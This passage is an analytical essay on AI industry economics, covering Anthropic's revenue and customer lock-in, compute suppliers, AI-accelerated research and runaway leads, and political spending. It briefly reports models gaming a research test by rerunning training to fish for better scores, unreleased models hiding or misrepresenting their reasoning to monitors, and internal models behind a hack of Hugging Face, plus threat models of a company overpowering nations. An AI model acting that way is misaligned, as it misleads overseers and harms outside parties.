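Anthropic's accounts show that its customers are staying and spending more. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means customers who were already paying a year earlier now pay, as a group, about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and together they provided 74% of revenue. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, adds that customers are moving from APIs to finished products, as Narayanan and Kapur would expect.

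Higher spending does not prove that customers would find it hard to leave, because satisfied customers also spend more. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released within the past six months. Locked-in customers would also move to the newest Claude, so this figure does not rule out lock-in. But it means Anthropic's sales depend on releasing good models often, and the company has not yet had to keep its customers while its models lagged behind competitors' for a long period.

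The third quarter was a mild test of whether Anthropic's customers would leave. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower growth partly to people disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Customers seem to respond quickly to quality when they decide where to spend more. But Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in three months, so customers did not rush to leave.

Large bills give customers a reason to consider other providers. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic still has to embed itself so deeply with its customers that switching becomes almost impossible.

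### Catalini's railway and its largest customer

Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT's business school, responded to the August dispute by arguing that developers will struggle to keep most of the profit from AI. To make money from an invention, a company also needs what economists call complementary assets, such as factories, data or a sales network. If competitors can easily copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever owns a complementary asset that they can't easily copy. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* gives the example of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner and then lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already had the engineers and sales staff that hospitals relied on.

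Catalini's main example is the Pennsylvania Railroad, which in 1876 was the world's largest freight carrier. Most of the oil it carried belonged to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When the railroad's affiliate, the Empire Transportation Company, began refining oil, it became a competitor of Standard Oil. Rockefeller demanded that Empire stop refining. The railroad's head, Tom Scott, refused, and Rockefeller moved his oil to rival lines.

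Scott tried to fill the empty trains by cutting prices, and sometimes paid other shippers rebates larger than the whole freight charge. A national railway strike in 1877 then used up the company's remaining money, and Empire's owners sold its assets to Standard Oil. Rockefeller controlled the freight and could send it by another route, so within months the Pennsylvania was paying Standard 20 cents a barrel even on oil it carried for Standard's competitors.

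In Catalini's comparison, AI developers are the railways, and Standard Oil is any business with a lot of AI work that it can send to another model. He compares companies that build applications to Sears, the mail-order retailer, which used the railways to raise its sales from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. Estimates for 1890 put the railways' private return at 3.5% and the return to society at 48%.

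Anthropic depends on its largest customers less than the railway did. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the top five together provided about 25%, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. A customer of that size can negotiate a good price, but it can't bankrupt Anthropic by leaving. But its threat to leave is more credible than Standard Oil's was, because a business that switches models may have a dozen to choose from, while Standard Oil depended on a physical network with only a few alternatives.

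Catalini accepts that developers will earn good money while their lead lasts. He thinks that once it ends, they must lock customers in or acquire scarce complements of their own, and that this explains their interest in chips and medicine. In medicine, a patent can turn a lead of a few months into years of exclusive sales.

### The profits of chip and cloud suppliers

Chips and data centres are the clearest case of a scarce complement. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, which means that Anthropic spent about $59 of every $100 customers paid on computing. That spending covered research as well as answering requests.

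As a rough estimate, if half of the $59 paid for chips, and chipmakers kept half of their revenue as profit, as NVIDIA did in its 2025 financial year, chipmakers would make about $15 from each $100 spent on Claude. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $3 per $100 in the third quarter. The real split will be different, partly because Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

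Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude, $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year. Augment also lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business. As both a supplier and Anthropic's largest investor, Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic's growth even if Anthropic earns little.

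These suppliers generally benefit when models are cheap, because people then use more computing. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* explains their enthusiasm for open-weight models with a maxim from the programmer Joel Spolsky: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." NVIDIA has committed $26 billion over five years to open models. A Letter a Day argues that it does so because every dollar of profit a closed developer takes is a dollar that customers do not spend on chips. In July, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. The letter (Microsoft, 2026) argues that businesses want protection from lock-in to one provider, but open weights also serve the signatories' own interests. The State of AI reports that Amazon signed too, despite its large stake in Anthropic.

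Amodei thinks open models would most benefit the owners of computing power, whom he described in his August reply to Baker as "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". Anyone could run one copy of an open model, but only a few companies could run millions at once.

Catalini agrees that a shortage of computing power concentrates profits in the short run, but he argues that hardware doesn't produce a single winner as readily as software does. Everyone can see where the shortage is, and high prices give investors a reason to build more capacity. Developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and governments are trying to secure their own supply.

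He is probably right about data centres, which many companies can build, and partly right about chip design, where Google and Amazon now offer alternatives to NVIDIA. His argument is weakest for chip production, because high prices bring in new suppliers only if someone else knows how to make the product. TSMC has had high profits and obvious demand for years, yet no competitor has matched its most advanced factories.

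Amodei's version also has a gap, because it counts AI developers among the owners of computing. Google owns a great deal of it, but Anthropic rents much of what it uses. If computing is the scarce resource, the companies Anthropic rents from would have the advantage, though long contracts would protect Anthropic until they expire.

Even if profit goes to the owners of complements, it may not spread as widely as Catalini expects. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, start from the same theory but predict a concentrated industry, because established companies control the infrastructure and can ration access to it. Either outcome is possible. Insurers and hospitals own thousands of separate collections of useful data, so profit from those would be widely shared. But a few companies own most of the large cloud businesses. If computing stays scarce, Google, Microsoft and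 Amazon would probably gain at the expense of independent developers, leaving economic power as concentrated as before.

### Customers in an arms race

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that some customers may always need the best model, however good the cheaper ones become. Most work only requires a model that is good enough for the task, but in cybersecurity the model has to be good enough to stop an attacker, who may have bought a better one. Smith expects the same in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and competitive advertising.

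Suppose two trading firms compete for $100 million a year in profit. With equally good models, they earn $50 million each. If only one has the best model, it earns $80 million and the other earns $20 million.

| | Rival has the ordinary model | Rival has the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the ordinary model | $50 million | $20 million |
| Firm buys the best model | $80 million, less its price | $50 million, less its price |

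The best model is worth $30 million a year to each firm whether or not the other buys it, so both will buy it at any price below that. Once both have it, each earns $50 million before paying for it, the same as when both used the ordinary model. The developer can therefore collect almost $60 million a year from two customers who are no better off than when neither had it. When a better model appears, both have to buy again.

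This is a good reason to expect very high prices for a model that is clearly ahead, but a weaker reason to expect those prices to last, because the example has only one seller. If two developers offer equally good models, buyers can use one's offer to bargain with the other, and the price falls towards cost as in any other market. Arms races make a lead more valuable, but they don't make it last longer. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models at hacking, so developers may not be able to charge such prices for long.

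The size of these markets also matters. Businesses and governments spend very roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. A quarter of that would give developers $50 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone earns in a year at its third-quarter rate. Smith would answer that spending will grow, since thieves who defeated a bank's defences could take an enormous amount. But developers sell their strongest hacking models to the fewest people, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Security firms that can't get access have to use open models or weaker closed ones.

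### When a developer competes with its customers

Developers can also earn more by selling the same kinds of products as their customers. They know which uses of their models are growing, and they decide who gets access to those models. A developer can notice that coding tools are selling well and build its own without seeing any customer's private data.

In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Claude access for Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on the model, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That was reasonable, but Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same programmers. In November 2026, OpenAI ended access for Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought it. OpenAI blamed past breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. Cursor was in a better position than Windsurf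 because it used several suppliers, and OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic.

The threat now extends well beyond coding. In February, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information to lawyers and other professionals, fell sharply. The falls reflected investors' fears about future competition, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic had taken customers from either company. Fortune (2026) reported further Anthropic products for human resources and investment banking the same month.

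How much a business should worry about competition from AI developers depends on what it owns besides software. A coding assistant may be little more than an interface and a set of instructions around someone else's model, and the model's developer can build both. An insurer has a licence, capital to pay claims, decades of loss records and legal responsibility for its decisions. Anthropic could take over much of the insurer's office work without becoming an insurer. It might then capture part of what the insurer now spends on salaries, which is much more than the insurer's software budget. Lorica notes that Anthropic values the output of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. Anthropic's own revenue forecast for 2028 is about half a percent of that.

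Customers also worry that an AI supplier will learn their business and then compete with them. The main American developers promise by default not to train their models on business customers' content, and there is no public evidence that they break this promise. But the promise may not cover what a developer's engineers learn while working inside a customer's company, or the tests and graded examples they create there. These are valuable for training, and the contract determines who owns them. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, tells buyers to ask any AI supplier whether it keeps their data and whether it intends to enter their business. These are sensible questions, although Palantir sells software that competes for the same budgets.

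Suppliers can also change their terms. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes how Anthropic introduced a mandatory 30-day retention period for data sent to Claude Fable 5, which made developers wonder whether to rely on any single supplier of closed models. An American export restriction then led Anthropic to switch the model off for all users worldwide. A customer with only one supplier has no protection against either event, however good their relationship.

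A business's strongest defence is to put its expertise into a model it controls. Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, tried this with six document-analysis tasks that its investors found trivial. The best closed models scored around 50%, and stayed below 80% even with careful instructions from Bridgewater's experts. Bridgewater then trained a Chinese open-weight model on examples its experts had labelled, and that model scored 84.7% and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The result covers one company and a narrow kind of work, and few businesses have Bridgewater's technical staff. A new closed model could also outperform the specialised one, but Bridgewater could then use its labelled examples to train the next open model.

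Catalini expects more companies to do this as developers move into finance, health, law and accounting, because each move gives existing customers another reason to leave. For most companies, a partial defence is more realistic. The insurer could keep its test cases and written procedures in its own systems, use open models for routine letters and try a second supplier's agent on real claims every few months. These steps cost money and give its AI worker less to learn from. But if they cut the cost of leaving from $3 million to $500,000, its supplier could overcharge it by only about $170,000 a year over the same three years.

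## How AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead

Lock-in matters most when competing models are about equally good. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks one company's systems could become so much better than everyone else's that customers and governments would have no real alternative. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues from three premises:

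1. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart in capability.
2. AI will come to speed up AI research enormously, so that each month brings far more progress than it does now.
3. When progress is that fast, the same gap in months is a much larger gap in capability.

She concludes that a company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers has "a good chance" of soon having far more powerful systems than any competitor. Human institutions and rival AI systems might then be unable to defend against the leading company's systems, and people would have to rely on those same systems, such as Claude, for protection.

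This argument can hold even if rivals catch up in as few months as they do now. But it requires a fast research feedback loop, and Cotra says much depends on how fast that loop is.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a rival follows the leader's path L months behind, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

capability lead = 2^(L/D)

With yearly doubling, a three-month lead puts the leader about 1.2 times ahead (L/D = 1/4). With monthly doubling, the same lead puts it 8 times ahead (L/D = 3).

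| Capability doubles every | Two-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.1 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The length of the lead matters as much as the speed of progress. OpenAI and Google overtook each other within weeks in early 2026. Even with monthly doubling, a two-week lead puts a company only 1.4 times ahead. So Cotra's conclusion depends on how far apart the companies are when research speeds up.

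It is also unclear what "8 times" means, because capability has no natural unit. A model with twice the benchmark score isn't twice as capable. Researchers sometimes use effective compute, the amount of computing a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with older methods. On that measure, an eightfold lead is smaller than it sounds. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow eightfold in under two years, even without better methods or cheaper chips.

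A lead is easier to interpret when it is measured in months of progress at the old pace. If research becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace, which is about the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A company that had GPT-5 while its competitors only had GPT-4 would have a big commercial advantage, but it's less obvious that it could overpower a country.

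The calculation also assumes that the rival stays exactly three months behind. If the leader sells access to its model, the rival could catch up sooner by distilling the model or using it for its own research. Theft could eliminate the lead. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, says China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

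But the gap in months could also grow. Suppose AI triples the leader's pace of research and doubles the rival's. After a year, the leader has made 12 months' more progress, measured at the old pace, than the rival, which would need another six months to cover it. This could happen if slightly better models are much better researchers. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several models a research task without internet access and found large differences in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But rivals are also using AI in research. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models.

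### Whether progress would accelerate or fade

Better AI can do research faster, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose AI does all the research, a system twice as capable works twice as fast, and each doubling of capability takes k times as much work as the one before. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if k is below 2 and slows down if k is above 2.

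Forecasters usually express this as a returns parameter, r, the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort doubles:

r = 1 / log₂ k

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months and a rival stays three months behind.

| Work for each new doubling | r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Capability lead after the first doubling | Capability lead after the fourth |
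|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 1.7 | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 times the last | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 times the last | 0.6 | 6, 9, 13.5, 20.3 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

In the top row the doublings keep getting shorter, and the formula gives infinite capability after 24 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, but a company could gain a large lead first. In the bottom row AI does all the research and the lead still shrinks, so automating research is not enough to produce a runaway leader. Nobody has measured r for a developer whose AI does all the research, because no such developer exists yet.

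Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a second essay, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that research labour and computing for experiments are about equally important, so that

speed of research = √(labour × computing for experiments)

With a fixed number of chips, doubling the labour makes research only about 1.41 times as fast. In the top row of the table, each doubling would then take 1.5/1.41, or about 1.06, times as long as the one before. Progress that would otherwise accelerate would slow gradually unless the developer kept adding chips.

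Time can limit research too. If an experiment takes two weeks and a project needs ten of them in sequence, the project takes at least 20 weeks however many AI researchers work on it. Better researchers might choose well enough to need only five experiments, but they would still have to wait at least ten weeks for the results.

The Decoder describes a scenario that Anthropic published in June, in which AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The company with the most chips, perhaps Google, would then have an advantage over the company with the best model today.

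### How much AI already speeds up research

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the division of computing between different kinds of work.

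The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) how Anthropic found that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded them from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). AI "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. No task reached level 5, but over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

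The rise is striking, though a Claude model did the grading and might have scored too high. The figure is also hard to convert into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger because Claude helps with most of the remaining tasks, but people spend time checking its work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined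 internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Outsiders can't fully examine the case for the higher figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

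If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, a three-month lead now equals 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, it equals 4.2 months. That would help Anthropic sell its models, but it's far from the kind of lead Cotra fears.

She thinks the estimate is more alarming than it looks, because AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and that part hasn't accelerated, so doubling overall progress requires better methods to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for uncertainty. In her model, labour is only half of what produces these methods, so she squares the wider range and gets a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find after months of faster progress, so she settles on roughly 10 times, as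 if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The match is weak support because people are bad at judging their own productivity. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

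The amount of code written is also an unreliable guide to how much AI speeds up research. An essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, discusses an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. If half of research time went on other work, and each new piece of code needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only double code output. An eightfold rise suggests either that AI speeds up the other work too or that much of the extra code is less useful.

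Cotra's model also implies that reaching the eightfold lead would take an enormous speed-up. Doubling every month instead of every year means progressing 12 times as fast. If half of past progress came from better methods and training runs keep growing at the old rate, those methods would have to arrive 23 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work about 530 times as fast, even before ideas became harder to find. This isn't impossible, because developers can run many copies of an AI researcher, but it is far beyond the roughly tenfold speed-up Cotra estimates today.

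### Can AI invent new methods?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to carry out a whole research project. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a way to improve a model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper or had internet access.

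Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier methods it had access to.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A human researcher would have to check such work closely, which would take up much of the time AI is supposed to save.

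The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, yet they still failed to match its results. They seem to have had trouble both finding the idea and carrying it out. But this is only one project, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

The result is compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers choose the questions and notice when something has gone wrong, while Claude does a growing share of the rest of the work. AI can speed up this kind of research a great deal without being able to do it alone. But the fastest versions of the feedback loop require AI to take over the researchers' tasks too, because otherwise progress depends on how quickly people can think and check results.

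Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test may overstate Claude's ability, since people are more likely to choose badly at difficult points.

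### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, thinks the human part of AI research could disappear soon. It forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher," which a company has when it would rather rely entirely on its AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI," which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task.

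In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a unanimous forecast that the first milestone would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that the second would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecaster had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change. The forecasters inferred from it that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the gain. They then projected several trends forward to estimate when the first milestone would arrive. Their full model gave February 2027, the growth in Claude's share of research gave late 2027, and the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028.

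Most of these dates depend on the same year of data from one company, so they don't independently confirm each other. Under the model, so large a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. The surprise could mean that AI is advancing faster than the model assumed, or that METR's estimate is too high. The group's earlier record also suggests some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

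In a stock-market filing quoted by Cotra, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That is consistent with an r above 1 but can't establish it, because a bottleneck in computing or human judgement might appear only after AI has done much more of the work.

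These forecasts could be right without any one company gaining a large lead. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reach the first milestone within weeks of each other, each will have rivals with similar systems.

### The case against a runaway lead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they doubt that the feedback loop will work as the forecasters describe. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results, which most tests of AI research use, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write papers on open-ended research questions, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

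AI's recent success in mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because choosing research questions is a different skill from finding proofs. A computer can check even a proof that was very hard to find, but nobody may know whether a research question deserves a month of computing until the month is over. If even a tenth of research work stayed human and couldn't go faster, research as a whole could go at most ten times as fast.

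The weakness of this case is that it relies on what current models can't do. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, and a run of accepted papers would be strong evidence against their case. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a runaway lead less likely. Narayanan and Kapur agree that the frontier will stay competitive, and call it "highly implausible" that recursive self-improvement will give one or more companies a sudden, decisive advantage.

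### Models that stay inside the company

A company could also keep its best model to itself. Rivals then couldn't distill the model or use it in their own research, while the company could use it to build the next one. Cotra raises this possibility, and leading companies are now discussing something similar for safety reasons.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Their accounts are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

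Withholding a model also hides the size of the lead. Suppose a rival's new model matches the best one Anthropic sells, but Anthropic internally uses a model six months ahead of both. Benchmarks of the models on sale would show a tie. At 1.9 times the old pace, the real gap would equal more than 11 months of progress at the old pace, and neither customers nor governments could see it.

A long delay would be expensive for Anthropic, which depends heavily on sales of its newest models. Some of Mills's sources favour an intermediate option, in which the company sells products for office work, science or mathematics that are built on its strongest model, without giving customers the model itself. The company would still earn money from the model, and rivals would find it harder to copy.

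The current situation is less like Cotra's scenario because Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, so neither is the sole leader, and both have struggled to control them. According to Mills's sources, some of the models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A system its owner can't control is dangerous, but it does not give the owner much power.

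### How quickly a better model could become power

Even a company with a much better model would need other resources to turn it into power. Cotra thinks that a company with sole access to a huge workforce of superintelligent AI could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military. She also worries about armed forces coming to depend on such a company. AI might design a weapon in days, but someone would still have to find a site, buy machine tools and materials, and test the result. Most frontier developers own no factories that could build such weapons. The main exception is xAI, which belongs to a rocket manufacturer.

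Slow physical steps also reduce the value of being ahead. Suppose a factory takes two years to build, and the leader's AI finishes the design three months before the rival's. Even if the leader's AI is eight times as capable, the leader will start production only three months earlier, unless its AI also finds a faster way to build.

Medicine has similar delays. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve, instant discovery would still leave seven years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck, but think people should ask how to make them faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. Because of patents, a three-month lead could still matter more in medicine than in manufacturing.

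A lead would produce results fastest where the work is entirely digital. A company could use a better model to trade in financial markets the same day, without waiting for a factory or a regulator. It could also find weaknesses in other people's software within hours, as Anthropic's Mythos has shown. Slow institutions are no protection against this, because they slow down the defenders. A hospital that takes six months to install a security update remains exposed throughout, even if a rival's AI found the same weakness and wrote the fix on the first day.

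## How a company's economic size could become political power

A company could also gain political power more slowly, by earning a large part of a country's income and spending some of it on influence. This would require enormous profits, but not weapons or a secret model.

### How much of a country's income one company could take

The calculation starts with everything a country pays for work and narrows it to one company's profit:

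company's share of GDP = labour's share of GDP × fraction of labour automated × share of that value developers capture × company's share of the market

Labour receives roughly 60% of American GDP. The two cases below both assume that AI takes over half of that work.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | 60% | 60% |
| Fraction of labour automated | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the value that developers capture | 10% | 60% |
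| One company's share of the market | 40% | 90% |
| Company's share of GDP | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Yearly amount in a $30 trillion economy | $360 billion | $4.9 trillion |
| Compared with federal revenue of $5.2 trillion | 7% | 93% |

Even in the low case, the company would make more than twice the profit Saudi Aramco made in 2022, one of the best years any company has had. But the federal government would collect 14 times as much, so the company's money alone would pose little threat to it. In the high case, the company's income would nearly equal the federal government's. The company would also be freer to choose how to spend its income, because Congress has already promised most federal revenue to pensioners, patients and lenders.

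Both cases assume the same level of automation, so the difference between them comes entirely from capture and market share. When each assumption in the low case is changed separately, automating all work instead of half raises the company's share of GDP to 2.4%, raising its market share to 90% gives 2.7%, and raising capture to 60% gives 7.2%. Someone who expects AI to do most of the world's work would therefore also need to explain why its suppliers would keep the proceeds.

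Past innovation suggests that AI companies will capture only a small share of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that rate, the company in the low case would earn about $80 billion. The share of value a company captures tends to rise with its market share, because a company with few rivals can charge more. This makes both the high and low extremes somewhat more likely than if the two factors were independent, although cheap open-weight models could limit even a near-monopolist's prices.

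The estimate is crude because it holds GDP fixed, leaves out foreign sales and values automated work at the wages people used to earn for it, although cheap AI would push the price of that work down. It still suggests how unusual the high case would be. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company now earns as much as 1% of world GDP, and $4.9 trillion would be about 4%.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined AI developers, chipmakers and application companies together taking in about $3 trillion a year. That is a tenth of American GDP, but it is revenue shared across a whole supply chain, so one developer's profit would probably be closer to the low case than the high one. He still expected personal fortunes "well into the trillions" (quoted in *Fortune*). John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, equivalent to $600 billion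 today, and Amodei pointed out that Elon Musk had already passed that amount before AI had much effect on the economy.

### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The most visible way to turn money into political influence is to spend it on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before November's midterm elections. The centre campaigns for tighter limits on such spending.

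Much of the money went to two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI is also among its largest donors. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it went towards elections.

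The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent money to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, while Public First spent money to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

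It did worse in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did most Republicans either network supported in close races. Sam Altman had concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

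Campaign money can do more than win close races, so Altman may have been too quick to write it off. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The spending could hardly affect those results, but it could earn the goodwill of people who were almost certain to sit in Congress. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

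The threat of campaign spending can also influence legislators. The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund and used it to punish unfriendly candidates. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend over $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar law, and that decision would not show up in election results.

The sums are also tiny beside the industry's income. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $180 million in about a day. The company in the low case could use 16 days' profit to pay for a federal election on the scale of 2024, which cost about $16 billion. It might not gain much from doing so, however. Heavy spending in 2026 drew attention to the industry when voters already disliked it, and spending a hundred times as much might have caused far more resentment.

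### Access, taxes and information

Some of the most valuable political influence costs almost nothing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how Amodei dined alone with President Trump on 27 September and took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the next day. Few voters could arrange either meeting. Access doesn't guarantee agreement, though, and two days after the dinner Trump publicly rejected new restrictions on AI.

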